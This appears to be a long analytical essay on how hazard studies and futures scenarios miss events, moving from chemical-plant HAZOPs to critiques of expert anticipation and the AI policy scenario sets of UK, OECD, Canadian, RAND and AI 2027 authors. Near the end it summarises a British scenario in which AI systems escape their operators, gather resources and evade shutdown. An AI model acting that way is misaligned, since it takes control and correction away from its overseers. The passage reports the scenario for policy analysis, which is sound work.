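The follow-up, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, using HAZOP, checklists and several other methods, and the project compared their work stage by stage. According to Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, the teams selected scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

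The teams disagreed far more about numbers. One expected the connection between a ship and its unloading arm to fail about once in 170 years, and another about once in 240,000 years. This exercise suggests that experts agree much more easily on the main entries in a list than on their probabilities.

The agreement is still weaker evidence of completeness than it sounds. The organisers identified the important events by comparing the seven teams' reports, so they could not count any that every team had missed. The teams had also visited the site together, read the same documents and agreed on common assumptions. And an ammonia store is a familiar kind of plant, where the worst accidents mostly involve ammonia escaping from a tank, pipe or hose.

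### Where the gaps tend to be

The Process Improvement Institute estimates that 70 to 80% of major plant accidents happen during start-up, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work. Yet it found that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it had audited did not analyse such work properly. This may be partly because ICI's first HAZOP study covered a large plant in steady operation. Rushton and colleagues also found that offshore companies handled non-routine work unevenly, and judged some of their procedures deficient.

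Teams also miss failures with a common cause. In MacGregor's cases, they considered pumps and valves failing one at a time and assumed that this covered a power cut. But a power cut can stop several pumps, disable some valves and turn off the electric heating of pipes at once, which may be much worse than any of these alone. Two of the three HAZOPs did not consider a fire around the equipment either.

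A HAZOP can miss hazards because the drawings omit them or are wrong. At Grindsted, the drawings did not show that the drain taps were aimed where they would splash the operator with hot water. HAZOP teams in MacGregor's study assumed that locked valves were in the positions shown, while the PFFM team had someone check them at the plant. At the coking unit, the PFFM team also covered equipment outside the HAZOP's scope, where it found another 425 causes and made 29 recommendations.

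A HAZOP study can also miss accidents because it divides the plant into nodes. In *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, Baybutt (2003) explains that this division helps a team concentrate but makes it harder to see accidents that begin in several parts of the plant. If a valve sticks in node 3 and an alarm fails in node 11, the team may discuss the two failures days apart and judge each one harmless. A team can add a node for the whole plant, but Baybutt doubts that this will always reveal such combinations. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that growing complexity calls for new models altogether.

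### Accidents outside what analysts expect

Accident researchers call an event an atypical scenario if standard hazard identification missed it because it departed from what analysts expected. Two European disasters are the usual examples. On 21 September 2001, about 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse and killed about 30 people. The site's safety studies had not treated an explosion there as a scenario to plan for. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. The petrol formed a large vapour cloud, which exploded with far more force than experts had thought possible in the open. Analysts had generally assumed the worst accident at such a depot would be a burning pool of fuel.

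Both types of accident had happened before. Ammonium nitrate had caused catastrophic explosions since the 1920s, and an overfilled petrol tank had led to a vapour explosion in Newark, New Jersey, in 1983. In Aven's terms, other people knew of such events, but the analysts either did not know of them or did not think they applied.

Nicola Paltrinieri and colleagues developed the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification (DyPASI) for such cases. Analysts start with an ordinary hazard study and draw its results as bow-tie diagrams, which put an accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then search accident reports, near misses and new research for events the study missed. They rank these by relevance and possible impact, add the most important to the diagrams as new chains of cause and effect, and look for safeguards that could interrupt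 each chain. They repeat the search as new information appears.

An analyst at a fuel depot who had searched this way in 2004 could have found the Newark accident and added a vapour explosion to the list, but colleagues could still have dismissed it as irrelevant to their own depot. DyPASI can also only supply a scenario if there has been an earlier event or at least some warning in the research, so an industry with few published accident reports will get less from it.

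### Poor execution or a limit of the method?

Many practitioners blame missed hazards on the way teams carry out HAZOPs. The Process Improvement Institute says a team will find nearly all the major accident scenarios if it has an experienced leader, experts on the unit, and accurate drawings and procedures, and if it analyses start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. In *HAZOP failure*, the HAZOP leader Feltoe (2013) holds the leader primarily responsible for the quality of the study, but adds that failings in the organisation can spoil the result. Kaszniak also attributes undetected hazards to continued misapplication of the techniques.

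The evidence largely supports them. At Grindsted, an analysis of the operating procedure found most of what the HAZOP had missed, as the Institute would predict. Even MacGregor, who wants to replace HAZOP, attributes many of the omissions in his three cases to shortcuts, such as not considering fire.

But the claim that HAZOP works if done right is hard to test, because people often decide whether a study was done right after learning what it missed. They can always blame an accident that nobody listed on the team's lack of some expertise. The Institute's own audits also suggest that most HAZOPs are not done right. Anyone relying on a finished study needs to know how well HAZOPs usually work, and a figure for the best teams would mislead them.

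Running a study better will not catch every accident either. Baybutt, who works for Primatech, gives ten reasons why a hazard review may miss an accident, and several would apply even to a careful team. The accident may involve a phenomenon that nobody has discovered, or a sequence too complicated to imagine. The team may have the crucial fact in its documents but not recognise its importance. Longer checklists can make people less attentive, and Baybutt thinks that using one well-known 46-page list throughout a study would tire the team enough to cancel the benefit. He has an interest in this argument too, since he was writing partly about lawsuits that accuse review teams of negligence, but even a well-run study cannot anticipate an undiscovered phenomenon.

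Better records would help settle the dispute. Some of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed wrote an entry for every guide word, while others recorded only the items that required action. An auditor who finds a hazard missing from the second kind of record can't tell whether the team never thought of it or discussed it and decided it was safe.

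## What do futures scholars object to in expert anticipation?

Futures studies is the academic field concerned with how societies imagine and plan for the future. While engineers who test a HAZOP ask how many hazards the team missed, futures scholars ask who gets to write the list and how it affects everyone else. They see writing such a list as a form of anticipation, their term for any practice that uses an imagined future to guide or justify action now. Some of them complain that too few people take part in anticipation, while the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complains that experts already do too much of it, at the expense of problems that exist today.

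### Whose future gets written

In *Colonising the future* (1993), the writer Ziauddin Sardar argues against a closed circle of authors. He says that scholars gain a reputation when others cite them, and newcomers then use bibliographies and textbooks to decide whom to read. In futures studies, Americans produced most of these guides and mostly listed other Americans. Teachers and governments elsewhere use what is easiest to find. Sardar concludes that planners in the Third World will therefore end up working towards futures that Western authors wrote.

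His evidence about the reading lists is strong. *Future Survey*, the field's main bibliography, covered more than 150 book publishers and 250 journals, but only in English, and its editor admitted that most entries were by Americans and about American problems. A 1992 UNESCO guide, meant for readers everywhere, contained four bibliographies and a single entry by a non-Western writer. A standard textbook listed 119 works, none by a non-Western author.

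The last step of the argument is weaker. Sardar says that Malaysia's national plan, Vision 2020, took its priorities from a US government report, but he doesn't compare the two documents. Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister who launched the plan, said he wanted Malaysia to become a developed country in its own mould. Sardar could reply that the goal of catching up with the industrial countries was itself borrowed.

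Sardar would also object to adding foreign ideas to a Western scenario. He accuses the physicist Fritjof Capra of taking Indian metaphysics out of context to repair Western science. He calls this habit the "More syndrome", after Thomas More, whose *Utopia* used reports about the peoples of America to address European concerns.

### Below the headline

Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist, objects instead that scenarios are too superficial. In *Pedagogy, Culture and Futures Studies* (1998), he asks whether the field's main job should be to take apart powerful people's images of the future. His method for doing so, causal layered analysis (also 1998), sorts what people say about an issue into four layers: the litany (the headline version), the social causes, the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and the myth or metaphor underneath.

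Suppose a scenario says that AI agents take over most customer-service work by 2030, and that 400,000 people in Manila lose their jobs. The four layers could look like this:

| Layer | What the scenario contains | What an analyst could change |
|---|---|---|
| Litany | "AI agents wipe out 400,000 call-centre jobs" | The number of jobs or the date |
| Social causes | Foreign banks cut costs, and the Philippines has relied on outsourcing | Taxes, retraining or unemployment pay |
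| Worldview | Poorer countries compete by selling cheap labour, and rich ones decide what technology does | Who owns the agents and who decides how to use them |
| Myth or metaphor | A race, in which whoever is slower loses | A harvest, which people share out |

A team can get four scenarios out of this example by varying the pace of AI progress and the price of the agents. The scenarios will differ in how many people are out of work and how soon, but all four keep the bottom two rows as they are. Inayatullah argues that such a set looks wider than it is, because its scenarios have different trends but share a worldview. Shell's 1995 and 1998 scenarios, which all took globalisation for granted, fit his description well.

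In an essay on images of the year 2000, Inayatullah gives two reasons why writers imagine new gadgets more easily than new institutions. People can see that someone made the gadgets but take institutions as given, and every institution has interests that resist change. Inayatullah also argues in the essay for a worker-owned sector of the economy. If the team rewrites the third row along those lines, it gets a future in which Manila's call-centre staff own the agents trained on their calls and live on the fees, a scenario it could not have produced by changing the pace or the price.

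The method gives no way to tell whether the analyst has found the right metaphor or whether another analyst's choice, such as replacing the race with a ladder, is better. It also does little to reveal omissions that have nothing to do with worldview. For example, if one software fault could stop every bank's AI agents at once, a HAZOP team would probably find that sooner than an analyst looking for myths.

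### When preparing becomes a way of governing

Vincanne Adams, Michelle Murphy and Adele Clarke, who study science and medicine, argued in 2009 that anticipation governs people in the present by making them feel they ought to know what may happen and prepare for it. Preparing costs money and changes how they live, even if the event never happens. For instance, a woman with a raised risk of breast cancer may take drugs for years to prevent a disease she would never have had. Whoever describes the future therefore gains some power over what others do now, and keeps it even if the future turns out differently.

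But the same is true of a flood wall, which few people object to. Their argument applies to all planning, so it becomes an objection only with a further premise, such as that the people harmed by a plan had no say in it. That premise can hold when planning is hidden. Reeves-Evison, in *The Art of Disciplined Imagination*, compares scenario planning to pipes and cables, which people rely on without noticing. Readers of a climate report see its conclusions but rarely think about the scenarios behind them, and companies and governments mostly do their scenario planning in private. Outsiders who can't examine a plan have to decide whether to trust the planner. Fosbrook finds that by the mid-1980s multinational companies were relying on the "charismatic authority" of scenario practitioners.

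Riel Miller, who led UNESCO's work on anticipation, proposes teaching people to anticipate for themselves, a skill he calls futures literacy. In his workshops, people first describe the future they expect and the one they want. They then work with an unfamiliar future, built on different assumptions, and ask what they had taken for granted in the first two. A teacher might notice that every future she pictured for 2050 had children sitting in classrooms. The workshop succeeds if she notices this, so its success is weak evidence of how many important futures the group has missed.

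### Nordmann's "if" and "then"

Nordmann's *If and Then* (2007) is about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The field's promoters were promising brain implants and very long lives, and ethicists had begun to debate whether everyone would have a right to them. Nordmann accused supporters and opponents of the same mistake. They start from a technology that might be possible (the "if"), move on to a consequence that needs attention now (the "then"), and forget that the technology was only a possibility.

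Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could ever stop people from ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He accepts this conditional as legitimate, but objects when it becomes the claim that anyone who doubts anti-ageing research today is complicit in murder.

He doesn't put this in terms of probability, but the mistake is easy to write that way. If A is the arrival of the technology and B is a crisis it causes, then

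P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If the technology has a 2% chance of arriving in the next 20 years and would cause a crisis in 90% of cases, the chance of a crisis by this route is 1.8%. Someone who treats the technology's arrival as certain prepares as though the chance were 90%.

Nordmann describes several ways in which the "if" gets lost. One is to extrapolate a trend. According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants, paralysed patients could transmit two bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, a few years later, and at that rate they might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from spelling out letters to transmitting thoughts.

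Both sides were partly right. In 2023 a team at Stanford reported that an implant had turned a patient's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. The forecast was too early, but much less fanciful than it seemed in 2007. The implant detects the brain's signals for moving the mouth and tongue, so Nordmann's distinction between detecting such signals and reading thoughts still holds.

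Another way is to shift the burden of proof, and Nordmann's example of this is AI. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that people should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann saw this as a slide from "we can't be sure" to "the two are equally likely". But in the passage he quotes, Bostrom only asks readers to consider a possibility, and human-level AI by 2050 looks much more likely now than it did then.

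Authors can also make a new technology seem like a continuation of older ones. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued that farming, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature, so brain implants would be nothing new. Nordmann answers that plumbing makes the world easier for people to live in without making them any less limited.

### Three reasons to stop at the "if"

Nordmann gives three arguments against this kind of speculation. The simplest is that foresight based on a trick of wording doesn't deserve to be taken seriously.

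The second objection is that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on a remote future is time not spent on other problems. While ethicists debated machines that read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods when switched on, and companies were putting radio tags and sensors into everyday surroundings. Critics of AI risk have taken up this argument most eagerly. It is partly a factual claim that attention to one problem reduces attention to another.

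Nordmann's third argument is that nobody can judge such a future at all. By the time a transforming technology has spread, its users will have changed and will value it differently, so judging it today on their behalf is paternalistic. This seems to prove too much. People in 2100 will also have adapted to a hotter climate, but Nordmann treats global warming as a proper subject of concern. He exempts it because the public first looked for evidence that the trend was real, and because the forecast needs no scientific breakthrough. Those are good reasons, but they belong to his first argument and don't answer this objection to the third.

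Nordmann's *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* later explained how to prepare without imagining a new era. Firefighters train for an airliner hitting a nuclear power station because versions of such accidents have happened, so they are learning what can go wrong in the world as it is. He thinks that looking too hard for the next breakthrough can even make people miss what already exists. Fracking, an old idea, surprised experts who expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

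This is close to what accident researchers recommend for atypical scenarios, and neither approach can identify a kind of accident that has never happened.

### The case for speculating anyway

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She argued that ethicists who avoid speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without guidance and would have to give up some of their most important work. She called speculation a red herring. She thought the important question was how much good an hour of thought can do, which depends on more than the scenario's likelihood. If the 1.8% crisis would kill a million people, the expected toll is 18,000 lives, which may justify more work than a certain but minor harm. In this reply, she accepts Nordmann's correction of the odds but rejects his conclusion. Her argument also depends on somebody's estimate of the 2%, which may be little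 more than a guess for a technology that nobody has built.

Roache also treats thought experiments as a form of speculative ethics. Nordmann replies that thought experiments are safe because everybody knows they are counterfactual, so nobody prepares for Descartes's evil demon. Nordmann is happy for people to imagine different worlds and ask whether they would like to live in them, as readers of utopias always have, so long as they don't present these worlds as things to come.

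Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment, takes a position in between. He holds that speculation has a place in thinking about new technologies if its authors make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it can't count as applied ethics, and he calls it explorative philosophy instead. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School proposes a similar rule that the more an author has to guess about a technology's features, the more the work should stay theoretical and refrain from practical advice. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defends speculation because it can reveal values that people overlook, suggest new ways to frame an issue and let people ask questions that nobody had raised.

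The American political scientist David Guston offered a programme, anticipatory governance, more than a rebuttal. It combines foresight with public engagement and brings social scientists into laboratories while research is under way. It responds to the old dilemma that a society can steer a technology most easily at the start, when it knows least about the effects. By the time it knows more, the technology is hard to change. Guston warned that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to prolong present injustices.

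Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, defends this programme by distinguishing four ways to use the future: to predict it, to plan a strategy, to explore possibilities, and to examine critically the futures that people already believe in. In his view, Nordmann's objections apply to attempts to know what will come, while Guston's school mostly aims at critical examination. But Urueña admits that this school has described its own practice briefly and vaguely. Readers often can't tell which of the four uses a set of scenarios is meant for, and may mistake an exploration for a forecast.

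### More futures or fewer?

| Critic | Complaint | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sardar | A small Western circle writes everyone's future | Authors from outside it |
| Inayatullah | Scenarios share one worldview | Scenarios that start from different worldviews |
| Adams, Murphy and Clarke | Imagined futures direct people's lives now | Mostly a diagnosis |
| Miller | People don't notice their own assumptions | Practice at noticing them |
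| Nordmann | Remote possibilities crowd out present problems | Less speculation |
| Guston | Societies respond to technology too late | Wider participation, earlier |

These remedies conflict. Suppose a foundation pays 12 groups in Nairobi, Jakarta and Lima to write their own scenarios of superintelligent AI. Sardar would probably see this as progress, at least if the groups chose the subject themselves. Nordmann would object that the scenarios distract from what AI is doing to people in those cities now. He might approve if the groups offered them as proposals for how to live, without suggesting that any of them is coming. *The Future as a Public Good* is closer to Sardar's remedy. It describes "stolen futures" that colonial rule denied to whole peoples, and proposes research in which participants work on their futures themselves.

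### Do different authors write different scenarios?

The case for more authors rests on a testable claim, that changing the authors changes what the scenarios contain. In *Futures Dreaming*, Milojevic and Inayatullah (2003) argue that this holds for fiction. They write that Western science fiction treats time as a line and builds the good society with technology, while non-Western writers more often see time as a cycle or a spiral and look for spiritual progress. This is a reading of literature with large exceptions, such as Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem*, the best-known Chinese science fiction novel, which is about physicists and an alien invasion.

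A study that Sardar criticises comes a little closer to testing his argument. For a 1989 book, Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt offered ten companies a list of 125 futurists. The 17 selected, mainly for their relevance to business, were all white men, most of them American, with an average age of 58. Coates and Jarratt then listed the subjects these men had generally ignored, including women, minorities, immigrants and religion, as Sardar's argument predicts. But the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether other futurists, such as women from Lagos and Delhi, would have covered those subjects, or what they would have left out instead.

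South Africa offers a better comparison. In the mid-1980s the mining company Anglo American, advised by Shell's former planner Pierre Wack, publicised two futures for the country. On the "high road" the white government negotiated with its opponents, and on the "low road" it did not, and the country slid towards ruin. In 1991 and 1992 a much more mixed group of 22 people met at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Stellenbosch. They included left-wing politicians and activists, trade unionists, academics and business people. Adam Kahane, a Shell planner, led the discussions and asked them to talk about what could happen rather than what they wanted. They came up with about 30 stories and cut them to four.

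In the first of four scenarios, "Ostrich", the government avoids a real settlement. In "Lame Duck", there is a settlement, but the transition is slow and the new government is too weak to act. In "Icarus", a popular elected government spends far more than it can afford, and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos", the government's policies are sustainable, and the country's people gradually become better off together.

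The first question is the same as Anglo American's, and the other two are new. Icarus is the most striking addition, because people on the left helped write a story in which a government of their own side ruins the economy. But the two sets of scenarios differed in date as well as authors. By 1991 Nelson Mandela was free and the government was already talking to his party, the African National Congress (ANC), so any group would have looked beyond whether to negotiate. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the change in content was due to the authors.

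People who describe Mont Fleur often go further and credit it with the ANC's cautious economic policy in government. One participant, Trevor Manuel, became finance minister in 1996, so a link is plausible. But the party was also under pressure from foreign investors and a falling currency, and might have become cautious anyway.

Mont Fleur also counts against a simple version of Sardar's argument, since South Africans used an oil company's method to write about their own country. Inayatullah might answer that the method came with a worldview, because growth and sound public finances are the scenarios' main measures of success.

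For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect their lives and society. The effects they imagined differed with their background and their attitudes to AI. The study had no expert panel for comparison, so it doesn't show what experts would have missed. It does suggest that the choice of writers affects the scenarios even within one country, and that a research team can collect a hundred scenarios about as easily as it can run a survey.

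### The same objections, applied to AI risk

Both kinds of objection have appeared in the debate about AI since 2024. Phar (2026) reports in *Why the world must take futures studies seriously* that Sardar now wants countries to do their own foresight as a defence against "digital colonialism". Most of the academic criticism follows Nordmann.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite his "if and then" in a review of journal articles on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes control from it. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 188 different articles and kept 81. Almost none discussed the material and social conditions this future would need, such as chips, electricity, investment and politics. Most treated AI as an agent whose abilities keep growing. Many gave dates or probabilities, which the reviewers think make guesses look more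 precise than they are.

The finding about missing conditions is useful and would be easy to act on. But the review covers only peer-reviewed articles, and by its own account blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Scenario sets written for policymakers do better on this point. For example, the Centre for Future Generations built one of its five scenarios around an arms race between the United States and China. The complaint about numbers is also only partly fair, because a number lets others check an author's forecast. One survey that several of the 81 articles cite gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, a date that now looks late.

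The review is less reliable on politics. Bareis and colleagues say that ties between Vice President JD Vance and investors such as Marc Andreessen helped make existential risk central to US policy. But Andreessen is a prominent opponent of warnings about existential risk, and Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bareis and colleagues also criticise a Californian bill, SB 1047, for dealing with models that did not yet exist. However, the bill would have applied only to models above a certain size and cost, so its requirements depended on such models being built, which preserves Nordmann's "if".

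The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argued in 2025 that artificial general intelligence had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who played down the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. His argument uses a possible future benefit to justify harm now. The institute adds that warnings about existential risk make AI look all-powerful, and so help the companies they are meant to restrain. It also thinks these warnings have narrowed the debate to whether to speed up or slow down. In terms of Inayatullah's layers, both sides picture AI development as a single road and argue about how fast to travel it.

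The AI Now Institute based part of its case on the "shallowness" of the models of the time, and dismissed tests such as Humanity's Last Exam as too narrow to show much. The best models scored under 10% on that test when it came out in January 2025. Scores have risen steeply since, so the institute can no longer rely much on shallowness, though it can still argue that a test with fixed answers is a poor stand-in for curing cancer.

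The people under criticism mostly deny that concern for the future displaces concern for the present. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist well known for warning about catastrophic risk, wrote in July 2024 that people had asked him to stop talking about it for the sake of harms already happening. He answered that democracies discuss many problems at once, and that nobody would tell climate campaigners to stop in order to protect the debate about child labour.

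Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe displace attention to present harms. Their three experiments, published in 2025, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence against displacement among the public. It is much weaker evidence about a ministry with few officials and one bill to draft, where time spent on one risk leaves less for others.

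By Nordmann's own test, human-level AI has become a present concern. He wrote that one can recognise a reasonable extrapolation without judging its plausibility, for example because it underpins research that someone is funding now. In 2007, human-level AI was a side interest for most funders, but several of the world's richest companies now say they intend to build it, and they spend accordingly. Nordmann would still have people question the companies' vision before they plan for its consequences.

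## Who writes the scenarios used in AI policy, and what do they take for granted?

Governments have begun to plan for very capable AI, and their officials often start from scenarios that others wrote. Most of the well-known sets come from a few government offices and think tanks in Britain, Canada, the United States, Paris and Brussels. These sets share some assumptions but differ on others, so they are less uniform than a reader of Sardar or Inayatullah would suspect from such a small group.

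### The main sets

The Government Office for Science wrote its 2023 and 2026 scenarios for the whole British government. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote the four scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes five scenarios that about 30 people discussed in Ottawa in March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, with particular attention to the European Union.

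RAND instead runs exercises, called "Day After AGI", in which participants play advisers to the US president during a crisis, much as players in Cold War exercises had to decide how to respond to a nuclear explosion near Mobile. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of one exercise in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten runs of another in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*.

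The most widely discussed scenario is probably AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small American research group. It is one detailed story with two endings. In one ending, the United States keeps racing China to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and in the other it slows down.

| Set | Written for | Who contributed | Horizon | What varies | What stays fixed |
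|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | UK officials | More than 70 experts and a small public exercise | 2030 | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | No new UK policy |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | UK officials | 13 departments and agencies, 16 named outside experts | 2030, with notes to 2040 | The same, plus job displacement | No new UK policy; AI improves well beyond its 2026 level |
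| Hobbs and colleagues | Governments in and around the OECD | Nine interviewed experts, national delegates, an expert group | 2030 | Pace of AI progress | Politics and ownership stay in the background |
| Centre for Future Generations | Policymakers, above all European ones | 20 outside experts | About 2029 to 2032 | Mainly pace and concentration of development | AI always disrupts society |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Canadian and other security officials | About 30 officials, researchers and company staff | 2030 | Capability, controllability, number of leading developers | Adoption, politics and outside shocks, for the most part |
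| Predd and colleagues; Shenk and colleagues | US government | The players, 119 of them in the second exercise | One crisis | The players' decisions | The crisis itself |
| AI 2027 | Officials and the public | Five authors and outside reviewers | Mostly to the end of 2027 | Whether the US slows down | Very fast progress; a race with China |

Large companies have their own sets of scenarios. Corporate strategy chiefs contributed to the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), which describes employment in 2030 under different combinations of AI progress and workers' skills.

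### Pace comes first

All the scenario sets that compare several futures vary the pace of AI progress, and they list it first. Hobbs and colleagues vary only that pace. In their four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

They partly make up for this with eight variants in which some abilities are more advanced than others. They score AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of continued progress, memory scores 3 instead of 4, and problem solving and social skills each score a point lower because both depend on remembering things. "Digital-Only AI" does professional work on a computer but can barely guide a robot. Such a system fits neither end of the British capability axis of 2023.

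None of the variants changes who owns the AI or what people do with it. Two countries with access to the same models could look very different in the 2030s if one bans AI from hospitals and the other can't afford it, and a set of scenarios that varies only capability won't show the difference.

The fast end of the range depends heavily on a single number. Hobbs and colleagues measure progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, and for software this had been doubling about every seven months. In the accelerating scenario, they assume each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from seven months, the total time for *n* doublings is then

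T = 7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Over the 56 months from the end of their evidence in October 2025 to roughly the middle of 2030, this gives about 15 doublings. A constant pace gives eight, so the accelerating case produces a final task length more than 100 times that of the constant case. The formula reaches infinity after 70 months, which makes it unsuitable for projections far beyond 2030. The 10% is an assumption, and at 5% there would be about ten doublings.

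### Do the sets leave out slow progress?

Most of the scenario sets don't take rapid AI progress for granted. Progress slows in two of the five British scenarios of 2026. The OECD and Canadian sets each include a stall, and one of the Centre's five scenarios is a plateau. The exceptions are AI 2027 and RAND's exercises. Mitre and Predd explain in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that RAND's programme accepts AI at or above human level as a "technically credible possibility", because assuming otherwise would leave the United States without ideas if such AI arrived.

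But "slow" means different things in different sets of scenarios. The Canadian stall leaves AI in 2030 barely better than in 2025, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota call it unlikely and include it to mark the edge of the range. The OECD's stall also begins after 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, so it can no longer stall at that level, but a planner can still use the scenario by moving its starting point.

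In "Slow Burn", the slowest of the UK Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering, and progress slows only after 2028. In its predecessor, "AI Disappoints", AI improved only somewhat on the early 2020s. The office had good reason to assume more capable AI in its slowest scenario, because actual systems had improved too. But the new set doesn't show officials what would happen if progress stopped next year.

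Scenario writers also tend to let an AI's capability determine other things, such as whether people can control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of control and three numbers of leading developers into 30 futures, and deliberately favoured the extreme ones, which they thought governments neglected. They kept futures with uncontrollable AI only if it was superintelligent, because weaker systems seem easier to control and people will adopt controllable ones more widely. This leaves out weaker AI that escapes control, so a Canadian official who read only the Ottawa scenarios would have no reason to plan for it. The British scenario "Open Frontier" does include this case. AI progress slows, but operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown.

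The scenarios show both benefits and harms from open models, which anyone can download and run. In Open Frontier, where they are central, they give businesses cheap AI and make countries less dependent on the United States, but also help criminals. In the Centre's plateau scenario, open models thrive without disaster in one ending and set off a wave of cyberattacks in the other. In the good ending, the big attempt at a more capable model fails, so the Centre does show a benign open future, but only with fairly weak AI.

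### A race between two countries

Rivalry between the United States and China shapes most of the scenario sets. The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, and three of them involve both countries. They cover how far the leading American developer is ahead of the leading Chinese one, whether the two governments are in an all-out race, and a treaty that both have signed, along with the EU and others. In Predd and colleagues' exercise, American spies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

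China rarely wins in these scenarios. American developers lead or share the lead in all five British scenarios of 2026, and China has not overtaken them by 2030 in any, although in Slow Burn the American lead is narrow and the market is moving in China's favour. The Centre seems to have ruled out a clear Chinese lead by accident. Unless there is a treaty, it discards futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. An American developer that far ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of the best Chinese one, so the rule doesn't exclude it. But the rule does exclude a Chinese developer with the same lead, if being behind counts as being less than a year ahead. The Centre defines the American lead differently when it explains the rule, which suggests that it did not intend this.

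Some scenarios don't depend on the race. The OECD set has no axis for geopolitics, and in the Centre's plateau scenario, talk of an arms race fades because policymakers and defence analysts no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage. Shenk and colleagues start with a virus that someone designed with AI. It is released by accident and causes a pandemic while governments and other groups try to get similar weapons.

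RAND's two exercises also show how much the choice of scenario affects the advice players give. Players facing the Chinese programme often recommended more investment and looser energy rules for American AI companies. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players facing the pandemic gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance. The two exercises also had different players, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a government that ran only the first would probably not come away with a plan for disease surveillance.

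### Countries that use other people's AI

Governments outside the two AI powers appear in these scenario sets mainly as customers or allies. Authors make an exception for their own region. In the Centre's plateau scenario, for instance, an unnamed EU country produces a company that almost matches the American and Chinese leaders. Profits leaving the UK are a major topic in the British scenarios.

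People from elsewhere contributed, but they were commenting on a structure that others had chosen, and Sardar's complaint was about who chooses it. Delegates from Brazil and India commented on the OECD paper, and the nine experts interviewed for it included one from Chile and one from Japan. The Centre thanks Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing.

A set of scenarios written in Nairobi might well have different axes. Hobbs and colleagues mention, only as background, that AI reasons much worse in languages with little training data and that worries about water temporarily halted a data centre in Chile. For Kenya's government, whether the best models work in Swahili could matter more than whether they reach superintelligence in 2030 or 2035. Access could be another axis. In the British scenario "Take-Off", the US government keeps the best systems to itself, then gives limited access to the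 other members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, and gives the public access some months later. A Kenyan planner would want a scenario that covers what happens if the US never gives Kenya access.

This is a guess about what Kenyan authors would write. They might also put the pace of AI first, since the Mont Fleur group in South Africa began with the same question the mining company had asked before it.

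### The government that never acts

The British scenario sets contain no new British policy by design, though the Government Office for Science acknowledged in the 2023 set that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

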